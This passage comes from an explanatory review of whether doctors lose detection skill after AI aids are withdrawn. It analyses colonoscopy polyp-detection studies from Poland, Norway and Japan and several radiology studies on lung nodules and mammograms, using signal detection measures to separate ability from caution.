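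Macnamara and colleagues cite research showing that automated systems change where people look and make them cross-check information less often. They also distinguish loss of skill from automation bias, in which people favour the machine's suggestion over better evidence, and from complacency, in which people fail to check whether the machine is working. Automation bias and complacency end when the machine is removed, because there is nothing left to accept or check, but a habit of looking in fewer places could last longer.

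### Lower effort

A person who is used to getting an answer in seconds may find it tedious to work one out. She may be as able as ever but skip more cases, hurry, or stop at the first plausible answer. In the fraction experiments by Liu, Christian and colleagues, people who had lost a chatbot were less persistent and less often correct. If effort is the problem, scores should improve when people have a good reason to try, such as a bonus for each correct answer, whereas a bonus can't quickly restore lost knowledge.

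Researchers need to record time and skipped cases as well as correct answers. Tatel found 122 results in which people appeared to have improved during a break. In 16 of them, the same study showed that people had become more accurate but slower, or faster but less accurate. They may have changed only how careful they were.

In Wu's puzzle experiment, the people who could buy help cheaply were slower after the help was removed but about as accurate as the others. Taking longer usually suggests that people are still trying, so missed learning explains this result better than low effort does.

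### More caution with the same ability

A radiologist looking for tumours can miss one that is there or report one that isn't. If she becomes more cautious about reporting tumours, she will miss more of them and raise fewer false alarms, even though she can tell tumours from healthy tissue as well as before.

Signal detection theory separates ability from caution. It assumes that every image gives the reader some feeling of suspicion. Images with a tumour produce a stronger feeling on average, but the two groups overlap because some tumours are faint and some healthy tissue looks odd. The reader reports a tumour whenever her suspicion passes a threshold. Her ability to discriminate, called sensitivity or d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups:

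d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of tumours she reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy images in which she reports a tumour. The function z turns a proportion into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

Suppose a clinician reads 100 images with a tumour and 100 without. A month after the software is removed, she reports 80 of the tumours and raises 20 false alarms. Her d′, which measures how well she tells the two kinds of image apart, is 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.68. A colleague in the same position reports only 60 tumours but raises only 8 false alarms, so his d′ is 0.25 − (−1.41), or about 1.66. He finds 20 fewer tumours but discriminates almost as well as she does. If he had reported 60 tumours and raised 20 false alarms, his d′ would have been about 1.09,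 and he would have been worse than her at telling the images apart.

A second number measures the threshold itself:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The value of c is 0 for the first reader and about 0.58 for her cautious colleague. If one person's scores changed from hers to his when an aid was removed, c would rise while d′ hardly changed. This could happen to a reader who was used to having her suspicions confirmed by the software and felt less sure of them without it. Removing an aid could also make a reader nervous about missing tumours, so that she reported more of them and raised more false alarms.

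Twenty missed tumours matter to patients whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If a reader missed them because she was cautious about reporting, the hospital can ask her to report anything even slightly suspicious, and she should soon find most of them again. The same instruction would mostly produce false alarms if she had lost the ability to recognise tumours.

An ordinary detection rate isn't enough to calculate d′, which measures how well a reader distinguishes diseased images from healthy ones. A clinic knows how many patients its doctors found polyps in, but not how many polyps they missed, so it can't calculate a hit rate. Researchers need a set of images with known answers, including many healthy ones. The formula for d′ also assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread in both groups of images, which researchers can check by asking readers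 how confident they are in each answer. d′ can fall because a reader has forgotten what a tumour looks like, never looked at the right spot, or rushed, so a lower d′ doesn't show which of these happened.

### Telling the causes apart

These causes often occur together. A doctor who hurries will search less of the image, and one who knows that she is out of practice may become more cautious. A good withdrawal test therefore combines several measurements:

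| Cause | What happens after the aid is removed | Measurement that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Decay through disuse | Scores fall below the users' own baseline and recover slowly, but faster than in first learning | An unaided baseline, then repeated unaided tests to compare relearning with how long novices take to learn |
| Missed learning | Scores stay near the baseline but below those of a control group | A control group that practises without the aid |
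| Changed attention | Scores fall sharply and probably recover quickly, with more misses in places where users never looked | Eye tracking, with separate counts of gaze errors and cognitive errors |
| Lower effort | Users skip or hurry more cases, and improve when they have a reason to try | Time per case, number of skipped cases, and a retest with a reward for accuracy |
| More caution | Hits and false alarms both fall, while d′ stays about the same | Cases with known answers, scored for both d′ and c |

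## Colonoscopy without AI polyp detection

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. She pushes the tube to the far end of the bowel and does most of her searching while slowly pulling it back out. She looks for polyps, growths on the bowel lining, and above all for adenomas. According to Science in Poland, these benign tumours can develop into colon cancer, so removing them can prevent it.

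The usual measure of how well a doctor searches is her adenoma detection rate, the percentage of her patients in whom she finds at least one adenoma. A doctor who finds adenomas in 50 of 200 patients has a rate of 25%, no matter how many she finds in each of the 50. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop or die of bowel cancer after the examination. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal *Endoscopy*, suggests that this is because the rate reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. A fall in the rate is therefore much more worrying if the doctor has become less thorough than if she has only stopped finding tiny growths that would never have harmed anyone.

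The software analyses the video during the examination and draws a box around each suspected polyp. The box was green in the system that some Polish clinics tried, according to Michigan Public (2025). The doctor decides whether the marked spot is a polyp and what to do about it. She also has to steer the camera to show the whole lining, because the software can't mark a polyp that the camera never showed.

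### A fall in detection at four Polish clinics

Four clinics in Poland introduced AI polyp detection software in late 2021 as part of ACCEPT, a trial of whether it worked. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues later used the trial's data to study how well doctors did when the software was off, and published their findings in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews the study for other gastroenterologists.

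Once the clinics had the software, they used it on randomly chosen days. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. Sixteen gastroenterologists and three surgeons performed these 1,443 colonoscopies. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average.

*Augmentation or erosion?* gives the counts for the unaided procedures, and Reiss's *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* gives the counts for the aided ones.

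| Period | Software | Colonoscopies | Patients with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before | Not yet introduced | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| Three months after | Off that day | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| Three months after | On that day | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for patients' age and sex and for lasting differences between doctors, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 0.69 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.89). The odds are the number of patients with an adenoma found divided by the number with none found. They were 226/569 before and 145/503 after, which gives an unadjusted ratio of 0.73. The adjustment therefore made the estimated fall slightly larger.

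The doctors switched between days with and without the software, and 47% of their colonoscopies in the later period were unaided. This was not a full withdrawal test, in which they would have stopped using the software before the final measurement. The study recorded an average of only 39 aided procedures per doctor, though the doctors may also have used the software on patients whom the study excluded.

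Doctors with so much unaided practice are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. If the software caused the fall, changed attention or lower effort is a better explanation. Budzyń and colleagues also lean towards this explanation, and cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen while such software was running. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, quotes their view that continuous exposure can leave clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without AI.

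According to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*, Romańczyk said that his team could not tell whether the doctors saw less without the software or performed the examination differently. The team also had not checked whether the fall reversed, because a change in the clinics' patients complicated further follow-up.

### Other explanations for the Polish result

The study had no control group of doctors who never used the software, and the mix of patients changed over those months. Women made up 62% of patients examined without the software before it was introduced and 55% of those examined without it afterwards. Men have more adenomas (in the study's model, being male multiplied the odds of a finding by 1.78), so this change should have raised the later detection rate by slightly less than 1 percentage point and can't explain a fall.

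Zhou is more concerned about differences that the researchers could not fully adjust for. She also points out that it is unclear from the paper whether every patient in the later unaided group was randomly assigned. If staff booked some high-risk patients for days when the software was on, there would have been fewer adenomas to find on the other days.

The doctors also became much busier. Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, reports that they did about twice as many colonoscopies after the software arrived and may have paid less attention to each one. In the study's records, the number rose from 795 to 1,382. The study did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which would show whether they were hurrying. Even with those times, the cause might have remained unclear, since a doctor who has come to rely on the software might also withdraw the camera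 faster when working without it.

Regression to the mean is another possibility, if the doctors happened to find adenomas unusually often in the three months before they started using the software. The baseline of 28.4% could have been high for these doctors, even though it was below the 35% target for American endoscopists. A longer baseline period would have helped to rule this out.

The other objection concerns the study's secondary results. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly, and neither did the number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

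This objection is weak for adenomas in general. The average fell by about 20%, from 0.54 per colonoscopy to 0.43, which almost exactly matches the relative fall in the detection rate. The 95% interval for the difference ran from a fall of 0.24 to a rise of 0.01, so the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, where the average hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). However, doctors found only about 50 of these in the first period and 40 in the second, and the interval includes changes of nearly half in either direction. Still, the figures are consistent with doctors missing more small adenomas while continuing to find the dangerous ones.

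Some letter writers accept the fall but debate what it means. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call it "skill reallocation" in a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention to something else. An endoscopist might watch each frame less closely and take more care to bring every fold of the bowel into view. They think this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is missing or wrong. The idea is reasonable, but it implies that some other part of the examination improved, which the Polish results don't show.

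Two other correspondents, Levartovsky and Kopylov, worry that the study may have understated the problem. It counted adenomas and cancers but left out sessile serrated lesions, which can also turn into cancer but look quite different from ordinary adenomas. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that the loss could be greater for these lesions because finding them takes more mental effort. They described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

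Doctors differ on whether a loss of skill would matter. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Rosenbluth that new technology has often made old skills obsolete without harm. Few doctors today could examine a heart as their predecessors did before the stethoscope. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist who wrote the journal's commentary on the study, answered that AI differs because people have to supervise it for as long as they use it. Developers train the software on data from a particular time, and its performance can change as the world changes.

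### What the result would mean for trials of the software

With the software on, the Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This is about 3 points better than they did unaided in the same months and about 3 points worse than they did before they had the software. In the notation of the earlier example:

A − U1 = (A − U0) + (U0 − U1)

3 = −3 + 6

A trial that compared only the aided and unaided days would have credited the software with 3 extra points. A comparison with the earlier baseline would have shown that it cost 3 points. (Neither difference is statistically significant, since each has a margin of error of about 4.5 points.)

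Trials could seriously overstate the software's benefit if using it makes doctors worse at finding adenomas without it. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with such software and 36.7% without it. If the doctors in the control groups had also been using the software on other patients, and had lost 6 percentage points of unaided detection as a result, the real benefit would be 2 points instead of 8. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and the other correspondents, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say control groups might have been affected in this way. Zhou thinks this is difficult to support without checking whether each trial's control doctors had used the software.

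Studies in ordinary practice often find less benefit than randomised trials do. At Zhou's hospital, doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with the software and 41.8% without it. Weakened control groups in the trials could produce this pattern if the studies in ordinary practice used doctors new to the software for comparison. But doctors may also use the software better when they know they are in a trial.

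One solution is to randomise whole hospitals, so that doctors in the control group never use the software. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, did this with hospitals for American veterans. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in cancer detection, one large study that randomised groups this way found that the software still raised detection. This suggests weakened control groups don't account for all the benefit, at least if the control doctors in that study had no access to the software.

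A change in patients could also explain the Polish figures. If patients in the later months had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen on both aided and unaided days, the software would really have added 3 points, and the doctors would have lost no skill. The aided figure fits this explanation as well as it fits deskilling.

### No clear change in Norway

The Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues came closer to a proper withdrawal test. Between November 2021 and June 2025, 13 doctors at three outpatient clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. Six doctors were experienced, having each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial. The other seven, called trainees here, had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers expected detection to improve with the software and hoped the improvement would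 last after the software was removed.

They counted the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| Group | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 31.9% of 678 | 39.5% of 651 | 36.3% of 476 |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% of 1,075 | 26.7% of 1,088 | 27.2% of 1,045 |

The software helped the trainees while they had it. After it was removed, their odds of detecting polyps were estimated to be close to the starting level (odds ratio 1.03, 95% interval 0.79 to 1.34), in a model that accounts for which doctor did each procedure. The unadjusted detection rate ended 4.4 points above its starting level, which is more than half of the improvement, but the doctors who did most of the colonoscopies in the last phase had been better at finding polyps from the start. Three trainees who had started with below-average detection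 rates did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies after the removal.

If each trainee had gone back to her original detection rate, the group's rate in the last phase would have been 35.8%, almost the same as the actual 36.3%. If each had kept the rate she reached with the software, it would have been about 43%. The trainees' dependence gap was therefore about 7 points. Nearly all of their improvement disappeared when the software was withdrawn, so in Salomon's terms it was mostly an effect *with* the technology rather than an effect *of* it.

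For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio for after against before was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower limit is the fall of about 5 points mentioned earlier, which comes from turning the odds back into a detection rate:

- Odds before the software: 304/771 = 0.394
- Lowest plausible odds after removal: 0.76 × 0.394 = 0.300
- Lowest plausible detection rate after removal: 0.300/1.300 = 23.1%

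Since these doctors started at 28.3%, the data are consistent with a fall nearly as large as the one in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed real differences because their sample was limited.

Neither odds ratio is adjusted for differences between patients. The researchers included a variable in their adjusted model only if it showed some effect by itself (p below 0.1), and the change from before to after did not. This probably makes the trainees' last phase look better than it was. Their patients' median age rose from 56 in the first phase to 61 in the last, and the share with inflammatory bowel disease fell from 26% to 15%. Doctors find more polyps in older patients and fewer in those with the disease, so the trainees had an easier job in the last phase but only matched their earlier performance. They could have lost a few points of skill without the results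 showing it. The bias is smaller for the experienced doctors and goes the other way. They saw fewer patients who had come for surveillance after an earlier polyp or cancer, which alone would lower detection by a little under 1 point.

The trainees may also have missed some learning. Their last-phase colonoscopies came on average 17 months after their first-phase ones, a long time for a trainee not to improve, though the trial had no control group to show how much improvement to expect. But the researchers cite a study in which trainees' detection stopped rising after their first 300 colonoscopies, and some of the Norwegian trainees had passed that number before the trial began.

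Pedersen and colleagues also looked at each doctor separately. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same, which the researchers take as a further sign that the software had no overall effect. These individual results are mostly noise. One trainee counts as worse because her detection rate fell from 22.9% to 17.6%, but the second rate is based on detections in 3 of 17 patients. A detection in one more of those patients would have raised it to 23.5%, and she would have counted as better. Even with 100 colonoscopies in each phase, a doctor's rate can easily change by 10 percentage points by chance.

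### Why the two studies might disagree

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. An odds ratio of 0.8, a fall of about 4 percentage points from a starting rate of 28%, lies inside both the Polish interval and the interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors. A rough test of the difference between the two odds ratios, based on the published intervals, gives a p-value of about 0.07. The software may have caused the same modest loss in both countries, with chance making it look larger in Poland and smaller in Norway.

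If the difference is real, timing might explain it. The Polish doctors did their unaided colonoscopies while they were still using the software on other days, and the Norwegians did theirs after they had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using the software. The last phase of their study lasted for months, so a dip in the first few weeks would have had little effect on the average. They could check this by comparing each doctor's first twenty unaided colonoscopies with later ones.

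The studies also counted different things. The Polish rate includes adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian rate includes polyps of any type that the doctor judged by eye to be at least 5 mm. A doctor who had stopped noticing 3 mm adenomas would do worse on the Polish measure but not on the Norwegian one. A loss limited to small adenomas would fit the Polish finding that detection of advanced adenomas did not decline. It would also be less serious, because doctors still disagree about how much finding the smallest adenomas helps patients.

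Another possible reason is that the experienced Norwegians gained too little from the software to become dependent on it. Their detection rate was slightly lower with it than before. Pedersen and colleagues mention that some doctors found its sound signal disturbing and that false alarms could be exhausting, so some of them may have largely ignored it. The Polish results weaken this explanation, because the doctors there also did no better with the software than before. An aid can change where people look even if it does not improve their results.

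Each experienced Norwegian doctor did between 100 and 312 colonoscopies with the software, compared with an average of 39 in the Polish records. If using the software reduces a doctor's skill, the Norwegians should have lost more. This makes it less likely that a lasting loss of ability caused the Polish result, and more likely that the cause was a short-lived change in attention or effort, or something unrelated to the software.

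### Longer use and training with the software

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period at a Japanese hospital. The hospital installed the software in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms from January 2021 to December 2023. As in Poland, the doctors did some colonoscopies with the software and some without it over the same period.

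*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, reports that unaided detection did not deteriorate over the three years. Doctors who had started with an adenoma detection rate of at least 25% even improved, and those who had started lower showed no significant change. (The editorial also describes the Polish fall as concentrated among less experienced doctors, which can't be right, since everyone in that study had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.)

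The doctors in the Japanese study used the software throughout, and their unaided performance did not get worse. This is a problem for the theory that unaided performance suffers only while doctors are still using the software on other days. However, Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors can improve for other reasons over three years, which could have hidden a loss. The study also took place at a single hospital, and the team included developers of the software.

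The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* points out that, in the Japanese data, doctors found significantly more adenomas of 6 mm or larger without the software than with it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter attributes this to the software distracting doctors with trivial growths, so that they miss more important ones. If so, the aid is harmful while it is on, which is a different problem from deskilling. But experienced doctors rarely overlook an invasive cancer, so a difference this large might also mean that sicker patients ended up in the rooms without the software, even though the two groups looked well matched. In that case, those rooms had more adenomas to find, which would have made a decline in the doctors' skill harder to see.

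*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it, which bears on how much any change in detection matters. ACCEPT, the trial that supplied the Polish data, was still running in early 2026, and *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* lists it among the studies that could settle the question.

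There is less evidence about doctors who learn with the software from the beginning. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared the later independent work of doctors who had trained with it and those who had trained in the usual way. They concluded that training with the software improved the quality of later colonoscopies, the opposite of what missed learning would produce. But the study included only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned to their training, so one or two talented people could account for the difference.

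A trial in the Syfrah database should give a better answer. Its organisers plan to randomise trainees into two groups. The trainees will have at least a year of training left and no structured experience with the software. The organisers will compare the groups after a year, then swap them and test again. Their main measure is the adenoma miss rate, the share of adenomas present that a doctor fails to find. Unlike a detection rate, it does not rise simply because a doctor's patients have more adenomas.

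## Reading scans after AI support stops

A colonoscopy can't be repeated, so the Polish and Norwegian researchers had to compare different patients before and after the software was introduced. Radiology allows a cleaner test because the images are stored. Researchers can show a radiologist a scan she reported years ago and see whether she reports the same findings now.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*, studied how radiologists read chest CT scans for lung nodules after they stopped using AI. These nodules are small spots that are usually harmless but are occasionally early cancers. Three senior radiologists had reported 980 scans before they had ever used AI for chest CT. They then used nodule-detecting software routinely for about 26 months. For the study, they stopped using it and each reread the scans she had originally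 signed, from the images alone. After a three-month washout period without AI, they reread all the scans in the same way.

| Reading | AI | Scans with at least one nodule reported |
|---|---|---|
| Original clinical report | Never used | 370 of 980 (37.8%) |
| First reread | Stopped after about 26 months | 260 of 980 (26.5%) |
| Second reread | Three months without it | 423 of 980 (43.2%) |

The adjusted odds of reporting a nodule were 0.595 times the original odds on the first reread (95% interval 0.530 to 0.667) and 1.253 times the original odds on the second (1.123 to 1.398). The raw counts give almost exactly the same ratios. The scans were the same at each reading, so the changes can't be due to differences between patients, which was one of the main doubts about the colonoscopy studies. Most of the change came from scans on which the largest reported nodule was 5 mm or less.

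The fall of 11 percentage points is nearly twice the one in the Polish study. But only three radiologists took part, so the result is much stronger evidence about them than about radiologists in general.

### What might have changed

The researchers worried that long reliance on AI changes how radiologists search. If the radiologists had become less thorough, then searched thoroughly again once they had to work alone, that would explain the fall, the recovery, and why small nodules were affected. It doesn't explain why they ended up 5 points above their original rate. Perhaps two years of seeing the software mark tiny nodules had taught them what to look for, and the benefit appeared only after their searching had recovered. That gain would be what Salomon calls an effect *of* the technology, but the study did not test for it.

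The radiologists may also have seen the nodules and left them out of their reports. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy of Lung Nodules in Chest Computed Tomography*, note that radiologists disagree about whether very small nodules matter, and so about whether to report them. A shift in how cautious radiologists are about reporting, the threshold c in signal detection theory, would affect these nodules in particular. If they were more cautious just after losing the software and less so three months later, this would fit the figures as well as a change in how they searched.

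Memory is a weaker explanation. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, notes that people search better when they have seen the same images before. That can't explain the fall, since familiarity should have helped on the first reread too. It could have helped more on the second, which came only three months after the first, whereas the first came more than two years after the original reports. But unless someone had told the radiologists what they had missed, a doctor who remembered a scan would also have remembered calling it clear. The number of scans with a reported nodule rose by 163 on the second reread, a large increase for familiarity to explain.

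The difference between clinical work and research is a more serious problem. Only the original reports were part of a patient's care, and a radiologist with more than 300 old scans to reread may not bother with a 3 mm dot. The bias could also go the other way. According to Cancer Research UK's *The CADET trial* (2008), researchers feared that radiologists reading old mammograms would flag more of them "just in case", because they were free of the pressure of real screening. The research setting might therefore account for the whole fall, or it might have hidden part of a larger one. Two people may also have searched each scan for the original report, because in some hospitals a junior radiologist drafts the report before a senior one revises it. Only one person searched each scan on the rereads.

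Both rereads were research exercises under the same conditions, so the setting can't explain the rise. The 17-point difference between them is therefore the best evidence in the study, and the best explanation is probably a temporary effect of losing the AI. But the radiologists might also have improved because they had practised rereading. A control group of radiologists who had never used AI, rereading their own old scans on the same schedule, could have shown whether practice explains the rise.

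### Why neither change is a change in accuracy

Wu, Xiang and colleagues had no reference standard to establish which of the 980 scans contained a nodule. Researchers usually create one using a panel of experts or later scans of the same patients. The team acknowledges that, without one, its figures describe what the radiologists reported but not how often they were right.

The invented figures below show how much this matters. Both versions match the number of scans on which the radiologists actually reported a nodule.

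| Reading | Scans reported | If 400 scans contain a nodule | If 250 scans contain a nodule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 370 | 340 found, 30 false alarms (91% of scans correct) | 240 found, 130 false alarms (86% correct) |
| First reread | 260 | 235 found, 25 false alarms (81% correct) | 240 found, 20 false alarms (97% correct) |
| Second reread | 423 | 390 found, 33 false alarms (96% correct) | 240 found, 183 false alarms (80% correct) |

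If 400 scans contain a nodule, the radiologists lost accuracy and then regained it. If only 250 do, they were most accurate just after they stopped using the AI. The second case is less believable, because it would mean that senior radiologists raised 130 false alarms in their ordinary work. But the true number could be between 250 and 400.

The high rate on the second reread doesn't prove that the radiologists' skill had returned, either. Doctors who had become worse at telling nodules from blood vessels might have made up for it by reporting everything that looked doubtful.

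Radiologists can also find more nodules without finding more disease. Radiology Business' *New real-world evidence supports the use of AI in lung cancer screening* describes a trial in which 911 people had a chest scan as part of a check-up in 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each scan to a radiologist with AI or one without. According to AuntMinnie, radiologists with AI reported nodules in 52.9% of people and recommended follow-up scans for 15.3%, compared with 32.6% and 7.4% for those without it. Over about seven months, nobody in either group was diagnosed with lung cancer, but the trial was too small and too short to show that the extra nodules were unimportant.

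### How a long average can hide a short dip

If the dip is real, a trial that pools several months of cases after the aid is withdrawn could easily miss it. Suppose the reporting rate starts D points below the baseline and climbs back in a straight line over R months. If the researchers average over T months, and T is at least as long as R, they will see an average shortfall of

D × R / (2T)

If performance falls by 11.2 points and recovers over three months, the average shortfall is 5.6 points over three months, 2.8 over six and 1.4 over a year. Under the earlier sample-size formula, ignoring clustering, detecting a fall of 11.2 points would take about 270 scans per phase, and detecting a fall of 2.8 points would take about 4,600. The Norwegian trial could have missed a temporary fall like this.

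The straight line is only a guess, because two rereads can't show when the recovery happened. It may have begun during the first reread, since rereading 300 chest scans takes longer than an afternoon. Sorting the scans by the order in which the radiologists reread them would show whether it did.

Whether a short dip in performance matters depends on why the aid is missing. If a hospital gives up its software permanently, a few weeks of worse performance may be tolerable. But most outages are short, so doctors would perform worse for the whole outage. Wu, Xiang and colleagues raise this concern, describing software downtime as a possible "vulnerability window".

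### Searching less when help is on its way

Eye tracking gives some support to the idea that readers search differently when they expect software to help them. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, studied the older kind of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. A radiologist using it first searches the image without the marks, then searches again with them showing. The researchers suspected that she might search less thoroughly the first time because she expects the software to catch what she misses.

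Researchers asked 52 people with no expertise to search artificial images for clusters of tiny calcium specks, a possible sign of breast cancer. Each person searched 100 images with software that marked possible clusters and 100 without it. The researchers tracked the eyes of 48 participants to measure how much of each image they looked at. Participants looked at significantly less of an image when they knew the software would mark it later, even though no marks were showing yet.

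The less thorough search did not clearly lead to more misses. On clusters that the software failed to mark, people did about as well with the software as without it (p = 0.38), though a modest increase in misses is still possible. Kunar cites Du-Crow's work to support the view that searching first harms performance, and mentions the reduced coverage but not the result for unmarked clusters, which can make the evidence seem stronger than it is. In her own experiment, people who searched first and then saw the marks missed fewer cancers than people who saw the marks from the start, with no increase in false alarms. The two results are compatible, because expecting marks may make people search less than they would without the software, while marks already on the screen may distract them even more.

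Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020), in *Suspicious minds*, then tested software that showed a mark only when someone clicked on a suspicious spot. People covered 66.0% of the image with this software and 65.1% without it, not a significant difference. We would expect this if the problem was people relying on software to catch what they missed, because this software can't mark a spot they never looked at.

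These participants had used the software for only minutes, and they searched less while it was still available, so the experiments don't show that a habit of searching less can outlast the software. The participants were also amateurs looking at artificial images, and Du-Crow and colleagues left testing expert radiologists to a future study. At most, the experiments suggest a plausible first step in explaining the nodule result. If radiologists also search less when they expect help, doing so every day for 26 months might turn it into a habit.

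### Three years of AI-assisted reports in Beijing

Liu, Wu and colleagues followed radiologists for longer but did not take the AI away. They examined reports on 12,889 patients at two Beijing hospitals between 2018 and 2022. In both hospitals a junior radiologist drafts a report and a senior one corrects it, so the researchers treated the senior's version as correct and counted the junior's errors.

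Anzhen Hospital introduced AI in January 2019, and the researchers followed its reports for three years afterwards:

| Period | Patients with a nodule in the final report | Nodules the junior missed | False alarms by the junior | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 39.3% | 8.4% | 2.4% | 95.3% |
| First year with AI | 54.6% | 7.1% | 7.4% | 92.8% |
| Second year | 55.2% | 4.4% | 13.3% | 91.6% |
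| Third year | 55.8% | 4.1% | 8.6% | 93.9% |

With AI, the junior radiologists missed fewer nodules but raised more false alarms. The researchers see a gradual improvement in accuracy after the initial drop, but the trend in how often seniors corrected the drafts was not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

The study does not measure how well the juniors could have done alone after years of using AI, because it classes every report after AI was introduced as AI-assisted. In the notation of the earlier example, it has U0 and three years of A, but no U1.

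The standard of comparison also changed. The seniors could see the AI's output too, and the share of patients with a nodule in the senior's final report rose from 39% to 55%. Some of that increase may be due to a different mix of patients, since the share of inpatients fell from 34% to 15%. But "accuracy" here means agreement with a senior who has seen the same AI marks as the junior, so if the AI marked a blood vessel as a nodule and both doctors accepted it, the junior's report would count as correct.

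Radiologists who regularly use software at one workplace but not at another provide a better view of how users of an aid perform without it. In *How will AI impact image interpretation process?*, Ridley describes four who read mammograms at a practice where software marked the images and at a hospital without it. Over three years they called back slightly more women for further tests at the site with the software, but the difference was not significant. The number of women called back is a poor measure of how many cancers the radiologists missed, and regular shifts without the software may have kept their skills fresh.

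### Why errors with the aid on are a different matter

Many experiments show that wrong prompts mislead people who read scans. Health Imaging's *Missing the mark* describes one in which people found 81% of targets without software. With software, they found 97% of the targets it marked but only 56% of those it failed to mark. The drop from 81% to 56% happened while the software was running, so it doesn't show whether these people had lost skill or how they would have done once the software was off.

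The participants in Kunar's experiment might well have returned to 81% once the software's marks were gone, because the marks had affected how likely an unmarked image was to contain a cancer. The participants, who had no medical training, searched 1,000 mammograms, of which 100 contained a cancer. The software left 695 images unmarked, and only 20 of those contained a cancer. An unmarked image therefore had a 2.9% chance of containing one, compared with 10% for the whole set, so it was sensible to search it less hard. Kunar also cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. People can therefore miss more cancers on unmarked images without having become worse at recognising them. Without the marks, the chance is 10% again and the reason to search less hard disappears.

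Kunar and her colleagues have called this over-reliance, and she writes that it affects people's "capacity to find a target when CAD technology failed". In these experiments the software marks the wrong place or nothing while the user still believes it is working, whereas in a withdrawal test the user knows it is gone. In a study of breast screening, Povyakalo and colleagues describe research on automation bias as comparing the errors a person makes with a device's help to those she makes without it. This comparison can be made without testing whether months of using the device have changed her unaided performance.

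The word "deskilling" can blur the distinction between using AI well and keeping one's skill after it is withdrawn. In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), eight trainee radiologists scored the severity of Covid pneumonia on 150 chest X-rays, 50 without AI, 50 with AI on request, and 50 with AI on the screen throughout. The researchers measured resistance to deskilling by whether the trainees overcame the AI's mistakes, and concluded that they did when the mistakes were large enough. This is encouraging about how the trainees use AI, but the researchers did not test them again after a period of relying on it.

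A radiologist could do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. She might accept every mark while the software is on but still read very well without it, or reject obviously wrong marks but miss small nodules when she has to find them herself. Researchers already have the equipment to study both in experts. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* describes an experiment that tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read mammograms with and without AI. The mammograms came from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. If the same radiologists repeated the unaided readings after a year of using AI, alongside a control group, researchers could see whether any decline was in searching or in recognition.

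## Flying without automation and finding the way without navigation aids

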